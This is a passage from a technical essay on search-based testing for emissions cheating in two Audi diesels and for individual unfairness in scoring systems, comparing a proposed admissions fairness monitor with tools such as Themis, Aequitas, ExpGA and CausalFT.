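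In rare cases the restricted search misses a violation. The full definition of robust cleanness can also cover outputs measured during the drive, and then the limit applies for as long as the cycle has stayed inside the band so far. Biewer and colleagues imagine a contract about fuel consumption and a car that uses so much fuel on some nearby cycle that the tank runs dry. The car has already broken the limit by then, but once it stops, it can't stay within 15 km/h of the standard speed until the end, so no complete cycle inside the band contains the violation.

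The emissions contract doesn't have this problem, because its only output is the average at the end of the drive. A hiring score is similar, since the system reads the whole file before it returns anything. In the hiring example, pairs of applicants more than about 0.5 apart could never be violations, so a search could skip them without missing any violations.

### Two Audis

Biewer and colleagues tried the search on two diesel cars, an Audi A6 Avant registered in June 2020 and its successor model, registered in 2021. They couldn't run it on the cars themselves because the search takes several hundred tries or more. Each try would mean driving for about twenty minutes on laboratory rollers, which rental companies usually forbid. Manufacturers don't publish simulation models of their cars' emissions, and the researchers wouldn't have trusted such models anyway.

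Instead, the researchers used data from road trips to predict the emissions. A phone app called LolaDrives collected data from the cars' diagnostic ports, including the speed, acceleration and NOx emissions in each second. To predict the emissions at a given speed and acceleration, the researchers averaged the emissions in all recorded seconds when the speed was within 2 km/h and the acceleration within 2 m/s² of those values. Doing this for every second of a cycle gave a prediction for the whole cycle.

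This predictor is rather crude. An acceleration of 2 m/s² takes a car from a standstill to 50 km/h in about seven seconds, so the average for steady driving may include seconds of brisk acceleration and hard braking. It also leaves out everything that happened earlier in the trip, such as whether the engine had warmed up.

A more serious limitation is that all the records come from the road. The prediction for the NEDC therefore estimates what the car would emit if its software treated the cycle like any other trip. If the software detected the official test and cleaned the exhaust better, the prediction would not reflect this, and the gap between the NEDC and a nearby cycle would look smaller than it was. So a search that relies on these predictions alone could easily miss the kind of cheating that caused the scandal.

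The researchers allowed a speed difference of 15 km/h, which leaves room for drivers' mistakes as well as deliberate changes. They calculated the allowed emissions gap by subtracting the legal laboratory limit for NOx, 80 mg/km, from the legal road limit. The road limit was 168 mg/km for cars registered by 2020 and 120 mg/km for later ones, so the allowed gap was 88 mg/km for the older car and 40 mg/km for the newer one.

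| | 2020 car | 2021 car |
|---|---|---|
| Road trips used for the predictions | 2 | 3 |
| Predicted NOx on the NEDC (mg/km) | 86 | 9 |
| Allowed gap | 88 | 40 |
| Highest emissions allowed on a nearby cycle | 174 | 49 |
| Predicted NOx on the cycle with the lowest margin | 182 | 11 |
| Margin | −8 | 38 |

For the 2020 car, the search found a violation. The gap between 182 and 86 is 96, which is 8 more than the contract allows. (Both the preprint and the journal version print 84 instead of 86 in one place, but only 86 gives a margin of −8.) The search stops at the first violation it finds, so there may be worse cycles. But this violation is narrow. If the prediction of 182 is 5 percent too high, the car's true emissions on that cycle are within the limit, and the prediction is based on only two road trips. The car had already failed the researchers' check against the official rules for road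 tests, so high emissions would not be very surprising.

For the 2021 car, the researchers ran the search 100 times, with up to 3,000 rounds each, and the lowest margin was 38. The highest possible margin was 40, so in up to 300,000 tries no cycle changed the predicted emissions by more than 2 mg/km. This is fairly good evidence that the predictor has no easily found violation, but it isn't proof, because the true minimum could be lower than 38.

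The result also depends on which trips the researchers used. They had recorded four with the 2021 car but left one out because, according to Biewer, its emissions were significantly higher than those of the other three. There may be a harmless explanation for the higher emissions, but the prediction of 9 mg/km is based only on the cleaner trips. If the car sometimes emits much more in ordinary driving, a tester looking for hidden behaviour would want to know why.

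Nobody had driven either of the two cycles on a real car when the journal article appeared in 2024. Biewer and colleagues left that step, the second half of a longer procedure, for future work. The tester first records ordinary trips, builds a predictor from them, and searches for a cycle whose predicted emissions break the limit. Then someone drives that cycle on rollers. If the car's measured emissions also break the limit, the violation is real. If they don't, the tester adds the new measurements to the predictor and searches again.

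Biewer's dissertation describes a test cycle, SineNEDC, which showed that a Nissan was not robustly clean. This is evidence from a real car that robust cleanness can expose suspicious behaviour, though the researchers had designed the cycle by a method other than this search.

A scoring system is much easier to test than a car. Each try takes a computer almost no time, so the search can run several hundred on the system itself, and the tester doesn't need a predictor.

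## A PhD admissions monitor: running the search for each applicant

Biewer and colleagues describe how to run the search at their imaginary university, where the admissions officer, Unica, oversees P's scores for 4,096 applicants. P reads only an applicant's university rank, grade average and test result. Baum and colleagues add that if Unica suspects unfairness, she must decide the case herself.

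FairnessMonitor searches for a counterpart as soon as P scores an applicant. A second program, FairnessAwareSystem, combines P with FairnessMonitor and turns the result into something Unica can read.

### The search around one applicant

FairnessMonitor needs access to P, a fairness contract, a proposal scheme and a value for $\beta$. For an applicant $x$, it works like this:

1. Start with a counterpart $y$ that is an exact copy of $x$. Calculate the fairness score $F(x, y)$ and record the pair.
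2. Change $y$ into a new counterpart $y'$ using the proposal scheme, and get P's score for $y'$.
3. Calculate $F(x, y')$. If it is lower than the recorded fairness score, record the new pair instead.
4. Decide whether to move from $y$ to $y'$, using the acceptance rule from the car tests with the fairness score as the margin.
5. If there is time left, go back to step 2. Otherwise return the recorded pair and its fairness score.

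The search for a car's violations stopped at the first one. This search runs for all of its allotted time because it aims to find the lowest fairness score it can, not just one below zero.

For example, in the altered hiring system, John has a skill mark of 0.20 and the skill subscore jumps at about 0.13. Suppose the subscore is flat on both sides of the jump and $\beta$ is 10. John and his exact copy have the same score, so the fairness score of the pair is $f(0)$, or 0.001. The first proposal lowers the copy's skill mark to 0.17. P's score doesn't change, but the two applicants are now further apart, so the allowed gap grows and the fairness score rises to 0.055. The search accepts this move with 58 percent probability.

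Suppose it does, and the next proposal is Synclair, with a skill mark of 0.13. Her fairness score with John is −0.054, so the search moves to her and records the pair. A third proposal has a skill mark of 0.12 and a fairness score of −0.036. The search will probably move there too, but it keeps John and Synclair on record because their fairness score is the lowest so far.

FairnessMonitor can also take a whole set of applicants. It then compares each counterpart with every applicant in the set and returns only the worst pair. A developer or regulator might test a system this way before anyone relies on it. Unica needs a result for each person, so FairnessAwareSystem runs a separate search for every applicant.

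### The normalised score

FairnessAwareSystem returns P's score for the applicant, the counterpart with its own score, and a normalised fairness score. To get this last number, it divides the fairness score by the allowed gap:

$$N(x, y) = \frac{F(x, y)}{f(d_{In}(x, y))} = 1 - \frac{d_{Out}(P(x), P(y))}{f(d_{In}(x, y))}.$$

A normalised score of 1 means that there is no gap at all, and 0 means that the gap is exactly as large as the contract allows. A score of −*n* means that the gap is *n* + 1 times the limit, so at −2 the gap is three times as large as it should be. The pairs from the hiring example have these scores:

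| Pair | Allowed gap | Actual gap | Fairness score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and his exact copy | 0.001 | 0 | +0.001 | 1 |
| John and Synthia, original system | 0.037 | 0.03 | +0.007 | 0.18 |
| John and Synclair, altered system | 0.126 | 0.18 | −0.054 | −0.43 |

### Three warnings

In the university example, the monitor returns a negative score for three of the 4,096 applicants.

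Alexa has a low score, and Unica would normally reject her. Her counterpart, Syntbad, has the same grades and test result but comes from the university one place below hers in the ranking. P gives him a much higher score, above the threshold. A slightly worse university should hardly help an applicant, and Unica can't tell from the pair why it does. She looks into the two universities and learns that Alexa's has mostly students of colour and Syntbad's does not. P doesn't take an applicant's race as an input, so the monitor's output could not have shown this.

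Biewer and colleagues call this a case of potential racial discrimination. It is only potential because a single pair can't show whether P penalises universities with many students of colour or its scores have an arbitrary dip at one place in the ranking. Unica could find out more by entering Alexa's grades and test result with other universities and checking which ones get low scores.

The second applicant is also called John, but he is not the John from the hiring example. His score is average, so he would go through to the next round, but his counterpart's is much lower. The violation shows only that the two scores are too far apart, so John's may be too high or the counterpart's too low. Unica reads John's file to settle the question and finds an infamous online university, a grade average of 1.8 and a test result of 13 percent. She decides that he is unlikely to succeed and rejects him.

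This use of the monitor is less comfortable. Unica looks at John's file because P's scores happen to jump near him. If P overrated everyone with a similar record by the same amount, there would be no violation nearby, and an equally weak applicant would pass without further review. After finding John, the university should at least check other applicants with similar records.

Eugene has a top score and his counterpart has an average one. Unica suspects that Eugene's score is too high, but he would pass the threshold either way, so she changes nothing. Biewer and colleagues conclude that the unfairness has no effect on him. It could still affect others if the university reuses the scores. For example, if the university later awards scholarships in order of score, Eugene might get one at someone else's expense.

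Three warnings are easy to deal with, but the researchers made up this number, and a real system with a strict contract might produce thousands. The researchers would take a large number of violations, or a worrying pattern among them, as a sign of a larger problem with P. Unica should then make sure nobody uses P until the reason is clear. Afterwards, the university might stop using P altogether, or stop using it just for the groups it treats badly. To find such groups, the university could log the results and compare how often each group has violations, without giving P or Unica any data on race or sex.

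### Why a perfect score means little

The monitor finds no violation for the other 4,093 applicants. Biewer and colleagues intend the positive scores to show how far an applicant is from unfair treatment, from 0 for "almost unfair" to 1 for "as fair as possible". But a calculation from the steps above shows that the algorithm as printed can't do this.

The exact copy in step 1 causes the problem. Its fairness score is $f(0)$, which is 0.001 in the hiring example, and the search replaces the recorded pair only when it finds a lower score. So the search reports a fair pair only if the gap comes within 0.001 of the limit.

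For example, the gap between John's and Synthia's scores under the original system is 82 percent of the limit, which a reviewer might well want to know. But their fairness score is 0.007, higher than the copy's, so the search doesn't record the pair. If the search finds nothing closer to the limit, it reports John as his own counterpart, with a perfect normalised score of 1.

If marks have two decimal places, every applicant also gets either a perfect normalised score of 1 or a terrible one, below about 0.03 and possibly negative. The nearest possible counterpart is 0.0045 away, and the allowed gap is at least 0.037. A fair pair can replace the copy only if its fairness score is below 0.001, so its normalised score must be below 0.001/0.037, or about 0.03.

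The same problem is more serious for contracts with $f(0) = 0$, which include every Lipschitz condition. The copy then has a fairness score of 0, so a pair that satisfies the contract by any margin can never replace it, and the normalised score becomes zero divided by zero. In a footnote, Biewer and colleagues suggest defining the result as a value between 0 and 1, depending on the context. The university would then choose in advance the score of almost every applicant without a violation.

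Leaving out the exact copy would help if marks are coarse, but if they can vary continuously, an almost exact copy causes the same problem. A better solution is to search for the lowest normalised score from the start. The copy then has a normalised score of 1, the highest possible, so any counterpart whose score differs from the applicant's replaces it. If the search reached Synthia, John's result would be 0.18 or lower instead of 1.

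### Which violation the reviewer sees

Minimising the fairness score first and normalising it afterwards also affects the warnings. Suppose that the search comes across two violations for the same applicant:

| | Allowed gap | Actual gap | Fairness score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant counterpart | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Near-identical counterpart | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −2 |

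The monitor reports the distant counterpart because that pair has the lower fairness score. Unica doesn't see the closer one, although its gap is three times the limit. Under the three-piece $f$ from the hiring example, the allowed gap is 0.50 for applicants about 0.25 apart, such as two people who differ by a quarter of the scale in every mark, and 0.01 for applicants about 0.001 apart. So Unica sees a comparison with a rather different person, which she could easily dismiss, instead of one with a nearly identical applicant.

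It also makes the normalised scores of different applicants hard to compare, which defeats their purpose. Suppose a second applicant has only the violation with the near-identical counterpart. The second applicant's score is −2 and the first applicant's is −0.1, even though the first has the same violation and another one. If Unica starts with the lowest normalised scores, she will reach the first applicant much later.

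Searching for the lowest normalised score would find the near twin, but that isn't always better. A gap of 0.03 is small, and at very short distances the limit can be so tight that trivial gaps get very low normalised scores. With a limit of 0.001, a gap of only 0.003 also has a normalised score of −2. The monitor could record the worst pair on each measure and show Unica both, without any extra queries.

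### What Biewer and colleagues proved

The researchers proved that guided search is sound, meaning that if FairnessMonitor returns a negative fairness score, P is not fair under the contract for the applicants in the search. The proof uses little more than the definition of fairness. The result holds only for systems that always give the same file the same score, because if P's scores varied from one run to the next, a gap between two scores might be due to chance.

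A violation of the contract is not necessarily discrimination. Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without a justifying reason. Their monitor looks only for similar cases that P treats differently, and it leaves Unica to judge whether the difference is justified. They also describe zero as a practical cut-off, since fairness may be too vague to have an exact boundary.

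A positive score, by contrast, doesn't prove that the applicant's treatment is fair, because the search can miss violations. It also doesn't give the probability that the treatment is fair.

Giving the search more time makes a miss less likely, but P has to score more counterparts. At 3,000 rounds per applicant, the number the researchers used for the cars, P would have to score about 12.3 million. Scoring them one at a time would take about three and a half hours at a thousandth of a second each, or 142 days at one second each.

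A university with such short files might not need a search. If the ranking lists 500 universities, grade averages run from 0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1, and test results are whole percentages, there are only about 2.1 million possible applicants. P could score all of them with about a sixth of the queries, and a computer could compare each real applicant with all possible counterparts. If it found no violation, that would prove fairness under the contract. This would be impractical with much longer files.

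### False reassurance and gaming

A normalised score of 1 gives the impression that P is proven fair to the applicant, especially if the scale describes it as "as fair as possible". Biewer and colleagues want to avoid this impression, warning that it could lead reviewers to trust P too much. It would be more honest to show how many counterparts the search has tried and which one came closest to a violation, not counting the applicant's exact copy.

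This also affects the researchers' argument that Unica can be morally responsible for her decisions only if she has good reason to believe her decisions don't create more unfairness. She has no such reason with P alone, and they argue that the monitor gives her a better view of P's fairness. That is convincing for Alexa, because Unica can examine Alexa's counterpart. For an applicant without a warning, the strength of Unica's reason depends on how good the search was.

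They also argue that the law requires technical measures like this one if they are the only way to ensure effective human oversight. But this assumes that the monitor would make oversight effective. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the monitor's designers, wrote in March 2026 that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

Biewer and colleagues suggest limiting applicants' access to their own results, because an applicant could change their file slightly to match the counterpart and get a better score. The risk depends on what the applicant learns from the counterpart. Alexa can't change where she studied. But in the altered hiring system, an applicant with a skill mark of 0.13 would learn that a mark of 0.20 adds 0.18 to the total, and might exaggerate her language skills to reach it. Counterparts with lower scores, like John's and Eugene's, don't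 show an applicant how to get a better score.

Keeping the results secret would also hurt honest applicants, because Syntbad's score is the best evidence Alexa could have for an appeal. One compromise would be to show applicants their counterparts after the decision and correct any unjustified jumps in P before the next round.

### Changing only protected attributes

*Unbiasing on the Fly* (Mamman, Basri and colleagues, 2024) proposed a monitor that also checks each decision as the system makes it and passes suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The monitor makes copies of an applicant's file that differ only in protected attributes such as sex, race or age. If any copy gets a different outcome, the reviewer sees it next to the original, with an explanation of how the model reached both results, and may override the decision. If every copy gets the same outcome as the original, the decision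 stands.

This is much simpler than a falsification search. With two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, there are 40 combinations, so the program can cover them all with only 39 copies. It doesn't need a distance function, and it can't miss a discriminatory pair of this kind.

But the monitor would not have helped Alexa, because P uses only her university's rank, her grades and her test result, so her file contains no protected attribute to change. The monitor also checks for changed outcomes rather than large score gaps. If the outcome is whether an applicant passes a threshold, a one-point gap that crosses the threshold triggers a warning, but a thirty-point gap on one side of it does not. Mamman and colleagues presented their monitor as a conceptual model and left building and testing it for later.

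*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Remi that accounts for how protected attributes can affect the rest of a file. When it changes a husband's sex, for example, it also changes "husband" to "wife". Remi searches for discriminatory pairs in advance and derives simple rules describing the applicants for whom they occur. When a new applicant fits one of these rules, the system can withhold its decision and leave the case to a human reviewer.

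One test of Remi used a small hiring program that reads only college rank and years of experience. In the simulated population, ethnicity affects college rank, so Remi adjusted the rank whenever it changed an applicant's ethnicity. The hiring decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants, and Remi's 97 rules covered 98 percent of these cases. In tests on neural networks, using such rules to block or change decisions reduced discriminatory decisions by 40 to 70 percent.

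Remi could in principle catch a case like Alexa's, but only if someone can specify how race affects which university people attend. The simulation contained a formula for this, but a real university would have to estimate it. FairnessMonitor, by contrast, can find Syntbad without any information about race. Remi's rules also cover only the kinds of applicants for whom it has already found discriminatory pairs, so the lack of a warning doesn't prove fairness here either.

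### Since the proposal

In 2024 Biewer and colleagues were also working on an implementation for a real system. Neither the implementation nor their planned user studies seem to have appeared by late 2026.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a working fairness monitor from another group in Saarbrücken. The monitor tracks decisions as they come in and issues a warning when the rates for two groups differ by more than a set amount, but it doesn't make synthetic counterparts or single out an applicant for review.

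The closest user study, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested a dashboard that mostly shows results for groups. The researchers asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to look for bias in a system that suggests vacancies. One of the dashboard's four measures was the share of people whose result would change if a protected attribute such as sex were different.

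Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, but their median score on a test of how the dashboard and its measures work was only 40 percent before the tasks and 43 percent afterwards. How well they felt they understood the dashboard depended on their previous familiarity with such measures, not on their test scores. Unica's task might be easier in one respect, since she compares two files instead of interpreting four statistics. But unlike the participants, she also has to decide whether the counterpart is plausible, which of the two scores is wrong and whether anything justifies the gap.

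## Credit and income models: guided search compared with random testing

A fairness monitor can report only the violations its search finds. Biewer and colleagues had no real scoring system on which to measure how often their monitor finds a violation, but since 2018 software engineers have compared guided search with random testing on models that predict income or credit. These comparisons often use three public datasets. The census income data describe about 45,000 people in the United States, and models trained on them predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The German credit data describe 1,000 people with good or bad credit. The bank marketing data cover 45,211 clients of a Portuguese bank that wanted to predict who would open a term deposit.

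### Discriminatory pairs

Most of these tests look for discriminatory pairs instead of using a fairness contract. A discriminatory pair is two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or age, and receive different outcomes. For example, a model might predict an income above $50,000 for a married 40-year-old male accountant and below $50,000 for a woman whose file is otherwise identical.

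One can write this as a very narrow fairness contract. People who differ only in protected attributes are 0 apart, and all others are 1 apart. Two decisions are 0 apart if they are the same and 1 apart if they differ. The function $f$ allows no gap between decisions for people at distance 0 and any gap for people at distance 1. This contract compares people only with copies of themselves that differ in sex, race or age. John and Synclair from the hiring example are not a discriminatory pair under this contract because they differ in a skill mark. Alexa and Syntbad from the PhD example are not one either, because they differ in their universities.

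Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) point out in *Fairness Testing* that this standard is simpler than one based on a distance function, which an expert has to write. But as in Alexa's case, this standard misses discrimination through other attributes. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) give the example in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* of addresses in a city where some ethnic groups live mainly in certain areas.

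Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use a standard between the two. They let a pair also differ slightly in other attributes. They count only the model's high-confidence decisions, because almost any cut-off on income or age would otherwise produce violations.

To find discriminatory pairs, the tools in this section search among all possible files for ones where the protected attribute changes the outcome. I will call such a file discriminatory. FairnessMonitor, by contrast, starts from one applicant and searches for a counterpart. These tools don't need that search. If the protected attribute is sex and the data record two sexes, for example, each file has exactly one counterpart.

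### What random draws can establish

Suppose a share $p$ of all possible files is discriminatory and a tester draws $n$ files at random. Each draw misses with probability $1 - p$, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Share of discriminatory files | 1,000 draws | 3,000 draws | 30,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
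| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 26% | 95% |

If each random draw has probability $p$ of revealing a violation, a tester needs about $3/p$ draws for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Random testing is therefore quick when violations are common but impractical when they are very rare.

A tester can also use this formula when she finds nothing. If the share were 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 draws would all miss only 5 percent of the time. So after 3,000 misses, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the share is below about 0.1 percent. After $n$ misses, the limit is about $3/n$, which never reaches zero. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) makes a similar point, comparing fairness testing to software testing, which can prove the presence of bugs but not their absence.

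Random sampling can miss discriminatory inputs when they are rare. Udeshi and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that it will almost certainly find one if any exists. Their example is a model where 1 percent of inputs are discriminatory, and at that share 1,000 draws do almost always find one. But they also put the number of possible inputs to their own test models at a million. If only one of those were discriminatory, 1,000 draws would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

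### Themis: estimating a rate

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, the first well-known tool of this kind, in 2017. It uses random testing:

1. Draw a file at random, with every value of every attribute equally likely.
2. Get the model's decision, then change the protected attributes to each of their other possible values and get those decisions too.
3. If any decision differs from the original one, count the file as discriminatory.
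4. After a minimum number of files, calculate the share of hits and its margin of error. Stop if the margin is smaller than the tester asked for. Otherwise draw another file.

The margin of error is $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/r}$, where $p$ is the share of hits so far, $r$ is the number of files, and $z$ depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent). For example, with 100 hits in 1,000 files, the estimate is 10 percent, give or take 1.9 percentage points.

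The formula fails if there are no hits. Then $p$ is 0, so the margin is also 0, and Themis stops as soon as it reaches the minimum number of files. If the minimum were 100, the tester would get an estimate of zero with no apparent error, although the true share could be as high as 3 percent. The $3/n$ rule would give her that upper limit.

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 versions of eight programs trained on the census and credit data. Designers had modified 12 of the versions to avoid discrimination. One of these was a decision tree meant to be fair to both sexes, and the shares of men and women for whom it predicted a high income differed by only 0.52 percentage points. But changing the sex changed the prediction in 11.27 percent of files. The program favoured one sex in about 5.9 percent of files and the other in about 5.4 percent, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the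 overall shares. Changing the race changed the prediction in 38.4 percent of files.

The results show sampling error. Galhotra and colleagues proved that the gap between two groups cannot exceed the share of discriminatory files. Yet for a version trained to be fair about race, they measured a gap of 8.9 points between the sexes and a share of 7.2 percent, so the two estimates together must be off by at least 1.7 points. An error of that size matters for the many versions with a measured share below 1 percent, though hardly for one with a share of 38 percent.

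A more basic problem is that Themis measures a share of possible files, not of people. Galhotra and colleagues describe the 11 percent as a share of individuals, but drawing each attribute independently produces many combinations that few real people have, such as teenage widowers with doctorates. *FairLay-ML* (2023) raises the same concern about uniform sampling. It also reports that in 20 of 24 comparisons between two models, Themis gave the higher group discrimination score to the model that was less fair as judged by error rates on real data. The scores may therefore be useful for ranking models, even if they don't measure how many customers a bank treats unfairly.

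Themis can also use a list of files that represents the people a bank serves. In that case it calculates no margin of error, because the accuracy of the result depends on how well the list represents them.

### Aequitas: searching around the hits

Random testing spends most of its effort on files where nothing is wrong. A later survey, also called *Fairness Testing* (2022), gives this low success rate as the reason why newer tools turned to search. Udeshi and colleagues' tool, Aequitas, was the first to do so. It begins like Themis, with random draws, and then explores the surroundings of each discriminatory file it has found:

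1. Pick an attribute that isn't protected, such as working hours, and raise or lower it by one.
2. Test the new file with every value of the protected attribute.
3. If the new file is discriminatory, make the same attribute and the same direction slightly more likely next time. If not, make that direction slightly less likely.
4. Continue from the new file.

This works because most models' outputs change little when a file changes slightly. If the model treats a man and a woman with otherwise identical files differently, it will probably do so again if both work one hour more. Unlike the search in the car tests, Aequitas has no margin to lower, so its only feedback is whether each file was a hit. It also uses one set of probabilities for all files. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) criticises this because the attributes that matter for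 one file may not matter for another.

Udeshi and colleagues tested six income models trained on the census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They also estimated the true share of discriminatory inputs by averaging many rounds of random draws. The table gives results for four of the models. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

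| Model | Estimated true share | Hits in random testing | Hits in Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.33% | 0.18% | 1.22% |
| Support vector machine built to be fair | 3.86% | 3.45% | 70.32% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.35% | 2.90% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 8.34% | 34.98% |

Aequitas had a higher hit rate than random testing every time. It was also faster. For the neural network, it took 208 seconds to produce 10,000 discriminatory inputs, while random testing took 6,157 seconds.

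Aequitas's hit rate can't be used to estimate how common violations are. Random testing's hit rate was fairly close to the true share of discriminatory inputs for all four models, while Aequitas's was 4 to 18 times the true share. A tester couldn't correct for this, because the factor depends on how the discriminatory inputs cluster, which she doesn't know. She would even rank the models wrongly. The support vector machine built to be fair has less than half the random forest's share of discriminatory inputs, but Aequitas's hit rate was twice as high for it.

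Udeshi and colleagues added some of the inputs that Aequitas had found through guided search to the training data and retrained the models. They then used random draws to estimate the share of discriminatory inputs, which had fallen by 43 percent on average.

### Symbolic generation and ExpGA

In *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018) took a different approach, which later papers call symbolic generation. Their program works out which conditions led to the model's decision and reverses one of them, rather than making small changes to a file.

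Suppose a model refuses someone credit. The program queries the model on many similar files and fits a small decision tree to the answers. The tree might show that the refusal depended on three conditions: savings below 500, less than two years in the current job, and a loan above 4,000. The program reverses one condition, so that savings must now be at least 500. A constraint solver then finds values that satisfy the new set of conditions, and the program tests the resulting file with every value of the protected attributes.

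If the last file was discriminatory, the program reverses a low-confidence condition in the tree and keeps the others, so the new file is likely to be discriminatory too. Otherwise, it reverses a high-confidence condition, which moves the search to a different part of the model. The starting files come from several clusters of the training data, to spread the search out. Agarwal and colleagues report 3.72 times more successful tests than the best earlier method, Themis.

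ExpGA, by Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, is closer to a falsification search because a number guides it. It needs the model's predicted probabilities as well as its decisions. To choose its starting files, it ranks the attributes in each file by their influence on the prediction and keeps the files where the protected attribute ranks high, about a fifth of them. Then it repeats three steps:

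1. Calculate how much the predicted probability changes in each file if the protected attribute changes. Copy files into the next round at random, favouring those with large changes.
2. Swap some of the attributes between pairs of files.
3. Change a few unprotected values at random, and check whether any of the new files are discriminatory.

The size of the change in probability is an imperfect guide to whether the decision changes. Changing the recorded sex might lower a probability from 0.95 to 0.65, a large change that leaves the decision the same, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it. A search under a fairness contract for scores avoids this problem because the score gap that guides it also determines whether there is a violation.

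Fan and colleagues gave each tool an hour per model and averaged the results of 30 runs. These are the discriminatory files that the tools found in the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, out of all the files they tested:

| Model | ExpGA | Aequitas | Symbolic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 141,049 of 491,323 | 1,797 of 85,629 | 871 of 7,070 |
| Random forest | 156,259 of 274,521 | 1,210 of 56,776 | 595 of 10,906 |
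| Support vector machine | 145,226 of 804,328 | 386 of 109,706 | 0 of 1,119 |

ExpGA found far more unfair scores than the others, partly because it tested more files and partly because a larger share of its tests succeeded. To check how much the guidance contributed, Fan and colleagues kept the same starting files but replaced the genetic algorithm with random exploration. The success rate then never rose above 6 percent, and each unfair score took about six times as long to find.

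Symbolic generation was slow because it had to fit trees and solve constraints, but on the neural network 12 percent of its tests succeeded, compared with 2 percent for Aequitas. This higher success rate would matter to an outside auditor who has to pay for each query or can make only a few thousand.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is weak evidence that a model has no violations. In the bottom row of the table, symbolic generation tested 1,119 files on the support vector machine and found no violations, while ExpGA found more than 145,000 in the same model.

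If those 1,119 files had been drawn at random, a tester could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.27 percent of files were discriminatory. That calculation requires independent draws and a known chance of drawing each file. A guided search meets neither condition because it chooses each file based on the results of earlier ones. As a result, 1,000 tries may all fall in the same small region, and if that region is fair, the search provides no evidence about the rest.

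ExpGA's large count doesn't prove that violations are common either. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, calculate that a version of the census data with 11 attributes allows about 4.8 billion possible files. 145,000 discriminatory files would be 0.003 percent of that total, and random testing would need about 100,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding one. There may be many more that ExpGA did not find in its running time.

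The first phase of Aequitas draws files at random, so a tester can use it to set a valid upper limit on the share of discriminatory files. If 3,000 draws find none, the share is probably below 0.1 percent. The search that follows doesn't lower that limit.

### Guiding the search with causes

Du and Chen noticed that protected attributes seldom affect a prediction on their own. In the census data, age interacts strongly with marital status but much less with education. Existing tools ignore this and change all the unprotected attributes with equal readiness. Du and Chen's program, CausalFT, adds the missing information to a search tool that someone else has built:

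1. From the training data, estimate a causal graph, which is a diagram of which attributes influence which others.
2. Find the unprotected attribute that the protected one influences directly and most strongly. For age in the census data, this is marital status.
3. Treat both attributes as protected during the search. The two files in a pair may then differ in age and marital status, and the search changes only the remaining attributes.
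4. At the end, check each pair against the ordinary definition. If its files differ in both attributes, look in the real data for a file that differs from one of them only in age and gets a different outcome. If there is none, discard the pair.

Researchers combined CausalFT with six search tools, including symbolic generation and ExpGA, and tested four kinds of model on eight datasets. Each search produced 10,000 different files. They compared each tool with and without CausalFT on three measures of success, making 1,296 comparisons in total. CausalFT improved the results by a statistically significant amount in 1,209 of them, or 93 percent. It added at most about four and a half minutes of computing time.

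Du and Chen also tried choosing the second attribute by correlation instead of causation. The causal choice did better in 831 comparisons. In another 432, the two methods did about equally well, often because both had picked the same attribute.

The improvements were frequent but mostly modest. In Du and Chen's best example, a search for sex discrimination in a Dutch dataset found 3,440 discriminatory files instead of 3,020. With symbolic generation on the census data, the share of discriminatory files rose from 22.6 to 24.8 percent for one neural network. Results varied so little from run to run that even small differences were statistically significant.

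Two of the three measures are also questionable. Both compare how the model treats two groups, such as men and women, in the files the search produced, and Du and Chen count a larger gap as a success. But the search selected those files because they were likely to show discrimination, so the gap is weak evidence of how the model treats the two groups in general. The third measure, the count of discriminatory files, is more convincing. All six tools were already guided searches, so the study can't show how any of them compares with random testing.

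### Where random testing does as well

Guided search has less of an advantage when violations are easy to find. In the gearbox tests by Abbas and colleagues, random sampling did slightly better than guided search on the two easier requirements but failed in all 100 runs on the harder one. By the $3/n$ rule, its chance of success on the harder requirement was probably below 3 percent per run.

Even guided search missed the gearbox violation in 49 of 100 runs. Repeating the search helps, because if the runs are independent, five would all miss the violation only about 3 percent of the time. But this calculation requires a success rate measured on a known violation. A reviewer with a new applicant doesn't know whether a violation exists, let alone how hard it would be to find. A developer could roughly estimate the success rate by building a few artificial score jumps into a copy of the system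 and counting how many the search finds.

A guided search can also be badly suited to a model. When Fan and colleagues ran Aequitas on a random forest for an hour, its success rate was 2.1 percent, whereas Udeshi and colleagues' random draws on another random forest had a success rate of 8.3 percent. The comparison is loose because the two forests were trained separately and the tests differed in other ways, but it is a reason to run a few thousand random draws before trusting a more elaborate tool.

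The standard benchmarks may be fairly easy. Zhao and colleagues, who count violations in tree-based models exhaustively instead of sampling them, note that most models researchers use in such experiments are unfair. Tests on these models mainly show how quickly a tool can collect thousands of violations. A reviewer needs only one violation, but it must be near the applicant whose file she is reading. None of the census and credit tests measured how often a search finds such a violation.

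### A single applicant or a whole population

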